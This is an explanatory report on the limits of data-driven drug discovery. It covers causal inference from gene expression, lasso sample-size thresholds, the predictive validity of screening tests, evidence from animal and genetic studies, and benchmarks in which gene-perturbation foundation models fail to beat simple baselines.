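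In practice, biologists need more than 15 experiments, partly because they can't independently change 10,000 genes in a living cell. The proof also assumes that each experiment perfectly measures which genes are related, which in reality takes a very large number of cells. And Eberhardt and colleagues point out that intervening on a gene reveals what it influences but hides what influences it, since the experimenter has cut it off from its normal controls. Silencing TNIK can therefore show what TNIK does in a cell, but not why TNIK is high in scarred lungs.

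*Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) reports a more hopeful result for experiments on single genes chosen at random. In large simulated networks, the share of arrows whose direction the method fails to recover stays close to its average, so adding genes doesn't make the results more erratic. But when each gene has only a few connections, that average need not shrink towards zero as the network grows. The theorems also assume that silencing a gene detectably shifts every gene downstream of it, which is doubtful for the weak effects at the far end of a long pathway.

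### Loops, hidden causes and mixed cells

Much of this theory assumes that no gene acts back on itself through others. Such feedback is common in cells, as with TGF-β and IL-11 in lung scarring. If B raises C and C raises B, silencing either lowers the other, and no graph without loops can represent both results. Researchers can sometimes untangle a loop by measuring the cells repeatedly after a perturbation to see which molecule changes first, but stored tissue usually comes from a single moment.

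Two routes can also cancel out. If each unit of A raises C directly by 0.4 units and also raises a repressor by 0.8 units, and each unit of the repressor lowers C by 0.5, the net effect is zero. A and C are then uncorrelated, and a program would classify them as unrelated, even though C would rise with A if a drug blocked only the repressor's route.

Hidden variables cause a different error. An unmeasured shared cause, such as an infection or the activity of an unrecorded protein, can make the expression of two genes rise together. A program built on the assumption that all common causes were measured will then draw a link between them. Averin and colleagues describe newer methods that allow for hidden causes, but these often leave the ends of an arrow undetermined, which reflects the real uncertainty but doesn't help much in picking a target.

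A hidden variable can also make a real effect disappear. In *Inferential Mechanics Part 1*, Balabin and Kaiser (2026), of the drug company Avicenna Biosciences, describe an imaginary dataset of eight molecules from two families that attach to the same protein at different places. In one family, both molecules with a certain chemical group are potent and both without it are weak. In the other family, the reverse is true. Across all eight, half the molecules with the group are potent and so are half of those without it, so a model trained on them ignores the group, even though it determines potency within each family. The example is deliberately extreme, but the same arithmetic applies to patients. A gene that speeds up one subtype of a disease and slows another can look irrelevant in a mixed group.

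Tissue samples also mix cell types. Suppose fibroblasts have 10 units each of X and Y, two unrelated gene products, and all other cells have one unit of each. A sample with 20% fibroblasts averages 2.8 units of both, and a badly scarred sample with 60% fibroblasts averages 6.4 units of both. Across patients, X and Y rise together almost perfectly, but only because scarred lungs contain more fibroblasts. Measuring cells one at a time removes this problem, but the same molecule can still act on different genes in different cell types, so a link that researchers establish in cultured lung cells may be missing in a patient's immune cells.

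### When sparse methods work

The counts above include every gene as a possible cause, but perhaps only a few matter. Statisticians call such a problem sparse, and the best-known method for it is the lasso. It gives each gene a weight, chosen to minimise the prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. The penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, which leaves a short list of genes.

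Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, found how many patients the lasso needs to pick out exactly the right genes. If s is the number of relevant genes out of p, and the genes vary independently along bell curves, the threshold is:

n = 2s × ln(p − s) + s + 1

In large problems, the lasso almost always fails with fewer patients than this and almost always succeeds with more, provided the relevant effects are not too weak. For ten relevant genes among 20,000, the threshold is about 209 patients. Doubling the number of genes to 40,000 adds only 14 patients, because the threshold depends on the logarithm of that number. A hundred relevant genes would take about 2,080 patients, and the 100 patients in the lung study could reveal at most four. So a small dataset can be enough when very few genes matter and each has a strong effect, as might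 be the case in a disease like chronic myeloid leukaemia, which has a single genetic fault.

The threshold assumes independent genes, but genes in the same pathway rise and fall together. The lasso can tolerate some correlation, within the limit set by the irrepresentable condition, which requires that the relevant genes not predict any irrelevant gene too well. For example, let A and C be relevant and unrelated to each other, and let D be an irrelevant gene whose level is 0.6 × A + 0.6 × C plus noise. The two coefficients add up to 1.2, and the condition requires less than 1. One unit of weight on D can replace 0.6 units on A and 0.6 on C, which reduces the lasso's penalty from 1.2 to 1. The lasso therefore selects D, however many patients there are.

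Wang, Lengerich and colleagues (2018), in *Precision Lasso*, tested whether real data satisfy the condition. For each of three cancers, they used gene activity and two other kinds of molecular data from 504 to 617 patients. They picked genes at random to stand in for the relevant ones, repeating this 100 times for each number of genes. With more than ten relevant genes, the condition failed almost every time. Real disease genes are not a random sample, so the exact failure rate could differ, but genes in the same pathway are likely to be more correlated than random ones.

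Better methods exist for some kinds of correlation. One estimates the few shared factors that make genes move together, subtracts them, and chooses genes from what remains. In the simulations of *Factor-Adjusted Regularized Model Selection* (2016), with 100 samples and 500 variables, the ordinary lasso almost never found the right set when the condition was badly violated, while the adjusted method usually did. This works when shared factors explain the correlation, as they did in those simulations. If two genes are almost perfectly correlated, no method can determine from observational data which of them matters. Wang and colleagues found at least one pair with a correlation of 0.99 or more in six of their nine datasets.

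Bratsberg, Thoresen and Goeman (2025), in *Bad estimation, good prediction*, doubt that most diseases are sparse, with only a few relevant genes. In their preferred model, a few hidden factors, such as shared pathways, drive both the measured genes and the disease. Thousands of genes then carry a little information about the outcome, so any short list of them is somewhat arbitrary. The lasso can still predict well, because a handful of genes is enough to estimate how active the hidden factors are. The upper bound on its prediction error can even fall as the number of genes grows.

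The breast cancer data fit this explanation. Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, pooled 1,372 samples and repeatedly built gene lists from subsets of them. Lists built from 600 samples shared only 16.56% of their genes on average, but lists built from 300 samples agreed on 94.61% of the predictions. A company could reasonably use any of these lists to predict which patients will do badly, but a gene's presence on one list is not enough evidence to design a drug against it.

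### What information from elsewhere can do

A small dataset can be enough to adjust a model built on one group of patients for use in another, which is called transfer. Riley and colleagues show how far this can reduce the number of patients needed. If a developer keeps the old model's 20 weights and estimates only one number that scales them all up or down, p falls from 20 to 1 and the formula gives 85 patients instead of 1,698. Estimating the overall risk to within five percentage points may take more, up to 385 patients. Rescaling works if the variables matter in the same proportions in both groups. If a gene is harmful in one disease and harmless in another, no single multiplier can correct for it.

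Pretraining means first training a model on a large collection of other data, often without patient outcomes, so that it learns which genes vary together. If five hidden factors summarise most of this variation, the model has to estimate only five weights, instead of 20,000, from the 100 patients. Riley and colleagues' formula requires 62 patients for five weights when R² is 0.5, but 425 when it is 0.1. Pretraining should therefore help when a few common factors largely determine the outcome and the small dataset contains the same factors as the large one.

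A model pretrained on a large collection of only undisturbed cells can't be expected to reveal the direction of an arrow in a pathway. The pathways A→B→C and A←B→C give the same correlations in 100 cells and in 100 million, so more data of this kind can't tell them apart. The collection has to include perturbations or other information that reveals causal direction, and experiments have to test whether pretrained models succeed in practice.

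Prior knowledge can supply the direction of the arrows. If biologists already knew the order in which ten genes act, arrows could run only from earlier genes to later ones. There would be 45 possible arrows, each present or absent, and so 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, possible graphs. Without the order, there are about 119,000 times as many. With the order known, observational data could also distinguish among the remaining graphs, given enough patients and no hidden causes. In the three-gene example, only A→B→C would fit. Inherited DNA is a useful source of such knowledge because a disease doesn't change the variants a person was born with. If a variant that raises a gene's activity is also more common in people with the disease, the disease can't have caused the variant.

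Developers can also build published pathway maps into a model, so it has far fewer weights to learn. The gain depends on whether the map is right for the tissue and disease. In a large dataset, the data can outweigh an error in the map. With 100 patients they usually can't, and the mistake stays in the model.

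## What the training data measure and how far that is from patient benefit

Most large datasets in drug discovery record how tightly molecules bind to proteins or what happens to cells in a dish, but drug companies want to know whether a drug will help patients. A large dataset can make up for a shortage of patients only if it contains information relevant to that question. Predictive validity is how closely a laboratory or computer measure tracks the result in patients. When it is low, collecting more of the same measurements helps little.

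### Picking the best of many candidates

In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) model drug discovery mathematically as a search through a great many candidates, few of which would work in people. A screening test gives each candidate a score. Each candidate also has a true value, which is how well it would do in patients. Predictive validity, r, is the correlation between the scores and the true values across all the candidates.

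Suppose both follow bell curves with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A candidate that scores y then has an expected true value of r × y, because only part of a high score reflects real quality. If a company tests N candidates and picks the one with the highest score:

expected true value of the pick = r × expected highest of N random draws

The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is 2.51 on average, and the highest of 10,000 is 3.85. Two companies with different tests would therefore get:

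r = 0.5, N = 100: 0.5 × 2.51 = 1.25

r = 0.3, N = 10,000: 0.3 × 3.85 = 1.16

The company with the better test finds the better drug after testing a hundredth as many candidates. The other company would have to test about 40,000 to catch up, because the top score rises very slowly as a company tests more candidates.

This is a simplified version of the model. Scannell and Bosley calculate the positive predictive value, which is the share of candidates passing a test that really would work. Their equations give the following shares when one candidate in 100 would work in people:

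| r | Top 1 in 1,000 pass the test | Top 1 in 10,000 pass the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8% | 12% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 34% |
| 0.6 | 35% | 52% |

Raising r by 0.1 helps slightly more here than testing ten times as many candidates, and Scannell and Bosley found the same over much of the range they tried. They suspect that most people in drug discovery would consider a tenfold increase in testing large and a 0.1 change in r too small to notice.

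AI can score millions of molecules that nobody has made, but the value of those scores depends on the data used to train the model. Suppose a model predicts the result of a laboratory test with a correlation of 0.9, and the test has a correlation of 0.3 with patient benefit. If the model contains no other information about patients, its correlation with patient benefit is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. A developer who checks the model against held-back laboratory results will see only the 0.9 correlation. Scannell and Bosley also show that adding a second test can make a company's choices worse if that test agrees closely with the first but only weakly with results in patients.

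### What the model leaves out

Scannell and Bosley usually got similar results when they repeated the analysis with distributions other than bell curves. The assumption that good candidates are rare matters more than the choice of distribution. *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, a later paper by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, limits the argument to cases where fewer than about 10% of candidates would work. The argument therefore applies more to laboratory and animal research than to clinical trials.

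A test can also work well for some diseases and badly for others, which a single value of r does not show. From 1955 the US National Cancer Institute screened drugs on mouse leukaemia cells, which divide quickly. Scannell and colleagues explain that such tests found drugs that worked well in childhood leukaemia and other fast-growing cancers but had limited use in most slower-growing ones. A model trained on those results would have the same limitation, however many drugs the dataset contained.

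The history of antibiotics fits the argument. In the 1930s, researchers tested a few hundred compounds on infected animals and found more useful drugs than companies did around 2000, when they tested about 10 million compounds against single bacterial proteins. The comparison is imperfect because the early researchers had no existing antibiotics to beat and may have found the easiest drugs. Scannell and Bosley are wary of the idea that the easiest drugs were found first, because people tend to call a drug easy to find only after somebody has found it. They suggest instead that a good test leads to good drugs, so the disease no longer needs new ones and research moves on to diseases with poor tests. This is a plausible reason for the long decline in success rates, but they offer it as a hypothesis.

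### What animal tests predict

Companies test drugs on animals before the first human trial, largely to assess their safety. Filipova and colleagues cite two studies that compared the results with what later happened in people. In one, animal tests detected 71% of the harmful effects seen in people, while tests on non-rodents alone detected 63% and tests on rodents alone 43%. In the other, by a consortium of drug companies, the tests had a sensitivity of 48% and a specificity of 84%.

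Suppose 20 of 100 drugs would harm people in a particular way. With that sensitivity and specificity, animal tests would flag about 10 of the 20 harmful drugs and 13 of the 80 harmless ones. Fewer than half of the flagged drugs would be harmful, which matches the 43% the second study reported. A drug that passed would still have about a 13% chance of causing the harm, compared with 20% before testing.

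Both studies are about harm, but the most commonly reported reason drugs fail in trials is that they don't work well enough. The studies also cover only drugs that reached people. If a company drops a drug because it poisoned rats, nobody finds out whether it would have poisoned patients too, so animal tests could be better or worse than these figures suggest. Filipova and colleagues cite a review that found published rates of agreement between animals and people ranging from 0% to 100% and could not identify what made translation succeed.

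Some laboratory findings can't be reproduced, even before anyone compares them with patients. *Managing risks in drug discovery* describes an analysis of 57 drug projects at one company, more than two-thirds of which had major discrepancies with the published data behind them. In another analysis, researchers tried to repeat 53 landmark cancer studies and confirmed the main findings of six. These rates are approximate because the definition of a successful repeat is loose. They still matter for AI because programs such as PandaOmics, which ranked rentosertib's target, TNIK, first among candidates, use published papers as an input.

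### Noise between laboratories

A test can also give different results when it is repeated. According to Scannell and colleagues, the correlation between repeated runs of some laboratory tests is below 0.7. If the noise is random, even a perfect model of the underlying quantity could not have a correlation above √0.7, or about 0.84, with the results of a single run of such a test.

In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in PROTAC Activity Prediction*, Klamt, Nejdl and Tang (2026) tried to measure how much this limits real models. PROTACs are molecules that bring a disease protein into contact with the cell's disposal system, which then destroys it. The researchers combined 10,748 measurements on 173 proteins and trained models to predict which molecules would be active. When they chose the test molecules at random, a fairly simple model had an AUC of 0.90. When they held back all the molecules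 for one protein at a time, which matches the situation of a company working on a new target, the average AUC across 65 proteins fell to 0.67.

Part of the drop from 0.90 to 0.67 comes from the scoring method. The 0.90 AUC was calculated by ranking the molecules for all proteins together, so a model scores higher if it learns which proteins are easy to destroy. Calculating the AUC for each protein separately and then averaging gives 0.755 on randomly chosen test molecules, so 0.755 is the fairer number to compare with 0.67.

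Klamt and colleagues think differences between laboratories are the main reason models don't perform better. For 36 proteins that several groups had studied, they held out one publication at a time for testing, and they estimate that these differences lower AUC by up to 0.124. The estimate may include more than noise, because different laboratories probably make different kinds of molecules. Testing a model on another group's results would then mean testing it on unfamiliar chemistry as well as a different way of measuring.

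Larger models did not help. Eight model designs reached broadly similar scores, and a protein model with 3 billion parameters gave slightly worse results than one with 150 million. Klamt and colleagues also tried 2,000 combinations of settings. The best had an AUC of 0.764, but it averaged 0.603 when they retrained it five times from different random starting points. By the same best-of-N calculation as before, chance alone would be expected to put the best of 2,000 equally good combinations about 0.167 above the average, which is close to the drop of 0.161. Retraining with five measured molecules from each new protein, and adding predictions of how the body would handle each molecule, raised the average from 0.668 to 0.705, a larger gain than the tuning gave.

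### One label for different measurements

Databases often store results from different kinds of experiments under the same name. *Gaps between medical biology and AI drug discovery* (Yin, Fu and Wang, 2025) gives an example for A2A, the receptor that the cancer drug EXS-21546 was designed to block. One experiment measured how well a compound displaced a radioactive molecule from the receptor in pieces of cell membrane. Another measured how well a compound stopped human white blood cells from becoming active. The database records both results as a Ki, a standard measure of binding strength, although the second also depends on what happens inside the cell after binding. A model trained on both treats them as the same quantity.

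Some errors are easier to fix. Many viruses make several proteins as one long chain and then cut it up. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (Elton and Estep, 2026) found that 31% of the viral records in BindingDB, a widely used database, needed this chain split correctly before a model could use them. When Elton and Estep continued training an existing model on 43,005 cleaned measurements, the correlation between its predictions and measured binding strength rose from 0.5 to 0.7. The gain comes from adding relevant data as well as from cleaning it, and better binding predictions are still a long way from patient benefit.

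### Familiar molecules and missing failures

Chemists usually start from a molecule that works and make close relatives of it. This makes sense because a custom-made compound costs about $1,000 and a round of design and testing takes about ten weeks. But the known active molecules belong to a few families partly because those are the ones chemists explored. In *D2ML*, Nigam, Amara and colleagues (2026) call this a streetlight effect, after the joke about the man who looks for his keys where the light is best.

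Kimia Therapeutics makes tiny amounts of thousands of compounds and tests them without purifying them. Nigam and colleagues at the company asked whether this cheap, rough data would help predict the results of careful tests. They had rough results for 26,538 compounds and careful ones for 163. When they trained a simple model only on careful results, its predictions had a correlation of 0.62 with the measured strength of 24 held-back compounds, but −0.03 for 84 new ones. Adding all the rough data changed the correlations to −0.01 for the first group and 0.35 for the second. With only 24 compounds, a correlation has a margin of error of about 0.4 either way, so some of this is luck. A neural network that handled each kind of measurement separately was more consistent, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.18. The team concludes that more data alone does not make predictions reliable.

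The company had chosen the 84 new compounds with an earlier set of neural networks. One was 233 times more potent against the intended protein than against a related protein that a drug should avoid, compared with 79 times for the most selective compound in the training data. Even a weak model can therefore help find molecules that do well in a particular test.

Missing data on failed compounds are harder to fill in. Only a tiny share of candidates ever reach people, and those have all passed earlier tests, so the correlation (r) between a test's results and patient benefit is very difficult to measure. If a test had a correlation of 0.5 with patient benefit across all candidates, and a company took only the top-scoring 1% into trials, the correlation among the drugs in those trials would be about 0.18. The company might conclude that a useful test was nearly worthless. A model trained on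 trial results has a similar problem, because it has no examples of how the kinds of drugs that companies reject affect people.

### Targets with genetic support

Some evidence about targets comes directly from people. Inherited variants linked to a disease are especially useful, because the disease can't have caused them.

In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) matched 29,476 pairs of drug targets and diseases with the results of genetic studies. A pair had genetic support if studies had linked the target's gene to the same disease or a very similar one. Pairs with support were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase 1 to the market as those without it. The ratio was 3.7 when the evidence came from Mendelian (single-gene) diseases. In most areas of medicine the advantage was largest in Phases 2 and 3, where trials test whether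 a drug works, as one would expect if genetic evidence helps identify targets that matter in the disease.

Drugs with genetic support might also be better in other ways, for instance because stronger companies developed them. Minikel and colleagues partly addressed this by using the fact that companies often test the same drug against several diseases. After accounting for how far each drug had got overall, they found that the odds of reaching a later stage were 82% higher for the diseases with genetic support. The molecule and the company are the same within each comparison, so they can't explain the difference.

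Most of the genetic evidence appeared after the drug programmes had begun, and few companies in the data were using such evidence to choose targets. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* therefore cautions that nobody yet knows how much success rates would rise if companies used genetic evidence from the start. Some have begun to, including Vertex and Regeneron, which Drug Target Review reports give priority to diseases with exceptionally strong human genetic evidence.

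Genetic support is also more useful for ranking targets that companies are already pursuing than for finding new ones. Minikel and colleagues found that, of 19 genes that cause inherited forms of type 2 diabetes or related syndromes, four (21%) are targets of marketed drugs. Large population studies have linked another 862 genes to diabetes, but only three of these are targets of marketed drugs. Many of these links are recent, though, and companies may not have had time to act on them.

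### AstraZeneca and Pfizer before and after

Two large companies have reported bigger improvements. AstraZeneca's success rate rose from 4% to 19% after it reformed how it chose and tested drugs. Pfizer's Phase 2 success rate rose from 19% to 53% in programmes that used biomarkers, according to *Challenges and potential of using digital biomarkers in healthcare and clinical trials* (Lieberwirth, Mittermaier and Stern, 2026).

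Biomarkers can show whether a drug reached and blocked its target. If the drug blocked its target and patients got no better, the target is probably wrong, as with Verge's ALS drug VRG50635. If the drug didn't block its target, the dose or the molecule may be at fault and the target could still be good. A company that finds this out early can drop the drug or change the dose before paying for a larger trial. These results would also make better training data than a bare record that a drug failed.

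Lieberwirth and colleagues credit biomarkers with the improvement at Pfizer, but a before-and-after comparison can't show that biomarkers caused it. AstraZeneca changed several things at once, and Filipova and colleagues list its work on choosing targets, modelling drug levels in the body, biomarkers, patient selection, safety testing and human-derived laboratory systems. Any of these could have produced most of the gain.

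Luck may also have contributed, because companies tend to reform after a bad run. If a company's true success rate were 10% and it developed 25 drugs, it would have more than a one-in-four chance of at most one success. Its next 25 drugs would probably do better even if it changed nothing. Large companies have more projects than this, so luck is unlikely to explain all of a nearly fivefold increase, but it could explain some.

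A higher success rate also doesn't necessarily mean more medicines. A company that develops 100 drugs with a 4% success rate and one that develops 20 with a 19% success rate both get about four, though the second spends far less. The success rate in one phase can also rise because failures move to an earlier phase. Suppose 60 drugs enter Phase 2 and 12 succeed, or 20%. If biomarkers in Phase 1 had ruled out 36 of the 48 that were going to fail, 24 drugs would have entered Phase 2 and the same 12 would have succeeded, or 50%.

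To isolate the effect of a reform, a company would have to apply it to some projects and not to similar ones in the same years. The genetic studies come closer because they compare drugs with and without genetic support from the same period, and sometimes different uses of the same drug.

### Whether organoids and patient data can close the gap

Many researchers think the answer is to collect data that is closer to patients, for example from organoids, which are small three-dimensional clusters of cells that reproduce some of the structure of an organ. Groenen objected that if human cells replaced mice, researchers still wouldn't know which mechanism matters in patients, and this objection applies to organoids too. Filipova and colleagues answered that human-derived models can help researchers choose targets and understand mechanisms, because differences between species distort the results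 less. Both points can be true, since a test on human cells may have a higher r than a mouse where the mouse is misleading, but it can't help much if nobody knows what to measure. Filipova and colleagues' reply gives no figure for how often organoids agree with patients to compare with the 71% for animals.

Early research on covid-19 shows why the type of cell matters. Elton and Estep explain that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, looked promising because it stopped the virus from entering monkey kidney cells and human liver cells in laboratory tests. It does not do this in human lung cells, so testing on those would have exposed the mistake. In March 2020, around half of the patients in US hospitals with covid-19 received the drug, which turned out not to work. Testing more drugs on the same kidney and liver cells would have produced more false leads of this kind.

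A simple test can be useful. Research on drugs that attack the hepatitis C virus directly was impractical until scientists developed replicons, which copy viral RNA inside cultured cells. A replicon is much simpler than an organ, but it reproduces the process that the drugs had to stop. Tumour organoids look more realistic but can lack important features of real tumours. Scannell and colleagues point out that organoids grown from standard cell lines are genetically uniform and lack the tissue that surrounds a real tumour, whereas most advanced cancers contain a mixture of cells, some of which may resist a drug.

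Researchers can evaluate an organoid by testing drugs on it whose effects on people are already known. An industry group has proposed doing this for models of the human liver, using drugs known to damage the liver and safer drugs from the same classes. Scannell and colleagues consider the proposal an impressive start but note that it gives little guidance on doses or on how to judge whether a model's results match the known harm.

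The evidence for large patient datasets is stronger, at least for genetics. As population studies grew, the number of genes linked to type 2 diabetes rose from 217 to 862, and the number of marketed drug mechanisms with genetic support rose from five to seven out of 12. Minikel and colleagues also found that recent discoveries, which often involve variants with small effects, predicted success about as well as older ones. More data helped here because the data came from humans and concerned the cause of the disease.

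Other patient data can be abundant and still not measure benefit. Wearable sensors record patients' movements all day, and Lieberwirth and colleagues cite an estimate that a trial that would need 2,000 people if it used conventional memory tests would need only 262 if it measured how they walk. But a sensitive measure is useful only if a change in it matters to patients. The FDA initially rejected the use of a watch made by the health technology company Verily to measure Parkinson's disease. The watch's readings agreed with the standard rating scale, but the agency decided that they did not adequately capture how well patients could function.

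## Experiments on predicting how cells respond to gene changes

A model that has learned how a cell's genes act on one another should be able to predict the effect of switching one off. Biologists now run thousands of such experiments at once and can test a model by hiding some of the results from it. In the best-known test, published in 2025, seven neural networks did no better than simple arithmetic. Later studies found faults in the scoring and changed some of the rankings, but at the end of 2026 the best predictions for new kinds of cell still came largely from reusing measurements from other cells.

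### How the experiment works

Most of the data come from a method called Perturb-seq. Researchers start with a cell line, which is a population of cells they can keep growing in the laboratory. They use a form of the gene-editing tool CRISPR that turns a chosen gene down (CRISPR interference, or CRISPRi) or up (CRISPR activation) without cutting its DNA. Each cell receives instructions for one gene, or sometimes two, and control cells receive instructions that match no gene. The researchers then sequence the RNA in each cell. A cell makes RNA copies of the genes it is using, so the researchers can tell which gene they changed in that cell and how active thousands of others were. They average the cells that received the same instructions to get one activity profile for each gene change.

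Changing a gene shows what lies downstream of it, so these data are much better suited to learning pathways than stored tissue samples. To test a model, researchers train it on some of the gene changes and compare its predictions for the rest with the measured profiles.

Many of the models are foundation models, which are large neural networks that developers pretrain on a general dataset and then adapt to particular tasks. For single cells, that dataset is usually RNA measurements from millions of undisturbed cells. Developers hope that once a network has learned which genes' activity rises and falls together, it will need data from only a few gene-change experiments to predict the results of others.

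### Seven models against simple arithmetic

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) and two other neural networks (GEARS and CPA). scBERT, Geneformer and UCE were not designed for this task, so the researchers added a linear step to turn their output into predicted gene activity.

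The first task was to predict the effect of raising the activity of two genes at once. The data came from K562 cells, a leukaemia line, in which other researchers had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The team trained the models on all 100 single changes and 62 of the pairs, tested them on the other 62 pairs, and repeated this with five random splits. They measured error over the 1,000 most active genes with the L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between predicted and measured activity.

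They compared the models with two baselines. The "no change" baseline predicts that the cells will look like the controls. The additive baseline adds up the two single effects:

prediction for A and B together = (level with A raised) + (level with B raised) − (level in controls)

Here is an invented example with three measured genes, on a logarithmic scale where one unit is a doubling of activity:

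| Measured gene | Controls | A raised | B raised | Additive prediction | Measured with both raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7.1 |
| Y | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3.9 |
| Z | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 5.2 |

The additive baseline is almost exactly right for X and Y and far off for Z. It scores fairly well, with an L2 error of 1.8 compared with 4.0 for the no-change baseline, but Z is the gene that provides information about the pathway. A and B each raise Z by two units alone, and together they raise it by only slightly more. One explanation is that both act on Z through the same protein, which either can switch on fully. Biologists call a combined effect that differs from the sum a genetic interaction, and the additive baseline can never predict one. The interaction here is buffering, because the combined effect is smaller than the sum. If Z had risen to 9, the interaction would have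 been synergistic.

On the real data, all seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline. The result was the same when the team scored predictions for other sets of genes, or used the correlation between predicted and measured changes instead of the L2 distance.

A model with a high total error could still be good at spotting interactions, so the team tested that separately. They found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of gene pair and measured gene. No model detected them better than the no-change baseline did. That baseline can detect buffering because it predicts no effect where the sum of the single effects is large, and buffering was the most common of the team's three interaction types. The neural networks also predicted mostly buffering, and their rare predictions of synergy were seldom correct. For most genes, the predictions of scGPT, UCE and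 scBERT did not change with the genes whose activity the experimenters had raised, so these models had not learned the pathways involved.

### Genes that no training experiment had changed

For the second task, the models had to predict the effect of turning down a gene that had not been changed in the training data. GEARS does this using the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes do, and assumes that genes with similar functions have similar effects. scGPT is supposed to rely on relationships between genes that it learned in pretraining.

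Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used three datasets, two from K562 cells and one from RPE1, a line derived from the human retina. The simplest baseline was the mean, which predicts the average of all the training profiles whatever the gene. They also built a linear model:

predicted profiles = G × W × Pᵀ + b

G describes each measured gene with ten numbers that summarise how its activity varied across the training experiments. P describes each gene change with ten numbers, W is a ten-by-ten grid of learned weights, and b is the average profile. For a gene that nobody changed in training, the model uses that gene's ten numbers from G in place of the missing numbers in P. In effect, it assumes that turning down genes whose activity varied in similar ways will have similar effects.

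No neural network consistently beat the mean or the linear model. The team left out CPA, which can't do this task, and scFoundation, which needed genes that were missing from most of the data. They then replaced G in the linear model with the gene descriptions that scGPT and scFoundation had learned in pretraining. The modified model beat the mean but didn't consistently beat the plain linear model.

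Only the linear model with P taken from gene changes in a different cell line consistently outperformed the other methods. Its predictions were more accurate for genes that behaved similarly in both lines. As theory would suggest, pretraining on gene-change experiments therefore helped more than pretraining on undisturbed cells, which helped little.

To be fair to the models, the team asked their developers to review the code, and when CPA's developers sent a correction that made the results worse, the team reported the original, better results. But they mostly used default settings and limited GEARS and scFoundation to three days of further training. They also used only four datasets, chosen because the developers of GEARS, scGPT and scFoundation had used them, and kept gene changes that might not have worked. More tuning could have narrowed the gap, but settings are unlikely to fully explain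 a gap this consistent.

The earlier claims were based on comparisons with weaker methods. For single-gene changes, *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* compared GEARS with CPA, a no-change baseline and a method that spreads effects along an inferred gene network, but not with a baseline that predicts the mean.

### Why the average response scores so well

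Many gene changes have much the same effect. If a cell needs a gene to grow, turning it down tends to slow growth and set off a general stress response, whichever gene it is. Turbine, a company that builds simulated cells, warns in *Assessing a Virtual Cell's utility* that tests made up mostly of such essential genes inflate prediction scores for this reason.

Suppose a team measures the expression of 1,000 genes, and every gene change raises the same 50 by one unit, plus five others that differ each time. A model that always predicts only the shared 50 has a correlation of 0.95 with the measured responses. It misses the five genes that distinguish one change from another, which a biologist would need to work out a pathway.

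The problem is worse if the score compares gene activity levels instead of changes from the controls. The activity of most genes barely changes, so even a prediction of no change correlates almost perfectly with the result. *The Delta Gap* (2026) argues that the task is far harder than such correlations imply.

*Systema*, a framework for evaluating these models, tested two baselines built only from averages on ten datasets from five cell lines. They did about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT. For a pair of genes, one baseline takes the midpoint between the profiles for each gene changed alone, which is even cruder than adding their effects.

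Training can also push models towards predicting the average. Suppose a gene is equally likely to rise or fall by two units, and the model cannot tell which. If it predicts +2, its squared error is 0 half the time and 16 the other half, or 8 on average. If it predicts no change, its squared error is always 4. A model trained to minimise squared error will therefore predict the average of the possible outcomes when it is uncertain. *Diversity by Design* (2025) calls the resulting similarity between predictions mode collapse and reports that countering it improves models on well-calibrated measures.

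### Whether better measures rescue the models

Some researchers have replied that when a model only ties with the mean, the fault may lie with the score instead of the model. If a score can't separate the average response from a repeat of the real experiment, it can't identify a good model either. *AmbiModBench* (2026) tests this by starting with the average response to 490 gene changes, mixing in increasing amounts of a real repeat measurement, and recording how much each score improves. It also shuffles the gene labels, which should make any sensible score much worse. Some popular scores ignore the labels because they compare only the overall spread of values.

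This objection is strongest for the second task, where the models were compared mainly with the mean. It explains less of the result on the first task, because the test for interactions subtracts the additive prediction, so predicting a general response improves the score little. On that test, the models still did no better than predicting no change.

*A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) describes an error caused by copying predictions. Many models predict one average profile per gene change, but the software used to test which genes have changed significantly requires a group of cells. Developers therefore copy the profile, perhaps 100 times. The statistical test treats the copies as 100 independent cells with identical results, and with 100 control cells this multiplies the test statistic by about 7.6. Of 621 million combinations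 of gene change and measured gene, 67.1% came out as significant, including many where the predicted change in activity was under about 7%.

The length of the list matters most for precision, the share of the genes a model lists as changed that really did change. When the team lengthened the lists from 50 genes to as many as 4,000, the model with the best precision changed in 86.7% of their comparisons. Model rankings on the other measures were much steadier.

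Using only short lists, one comparison tested eight methods on six datasets, four of which covered more than 2,000 gene changes each. As of October 2026, the best method overall on this benchmark for unseen genes in a familiar cell line was a random forest, a standard method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. It used human knowledge of gene function from the Gene Ontology. A random forest using scFoundation's gene descriptions came second. That is a better result for foundation models than those from 2025, and the larger datasets may be part of the reason. It suggests that pretraining captures something useful about genes, which a simple predictor can use at least as well as a complicated one.

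Other results are mixed. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025), a Pfizer study, reports that a simple baseline beat the best neural networks. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, counts many benchmarks in which foundation models fail to beat linear models, and several recent ones that found measures on which foundation models do better. It treats the question as unresolved and advises choosing measures that suit the intended use.

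Newer models also attempt more and train on more data. *PRiMeFlow* (2026) presents one that predicts a whole population of differing cells instead of a single average. Its developers tested it with PerturBench, a public set of tasks whose measures include some based on rank, which check whether predictions are specific to each change. Pharma Focus Asia's *Meaningful Advances in Virtual Cells* reports that the non-profit Arc Institute trained its State model on nearly 170 million unperturbed cells and over 100 million perturbed ones.

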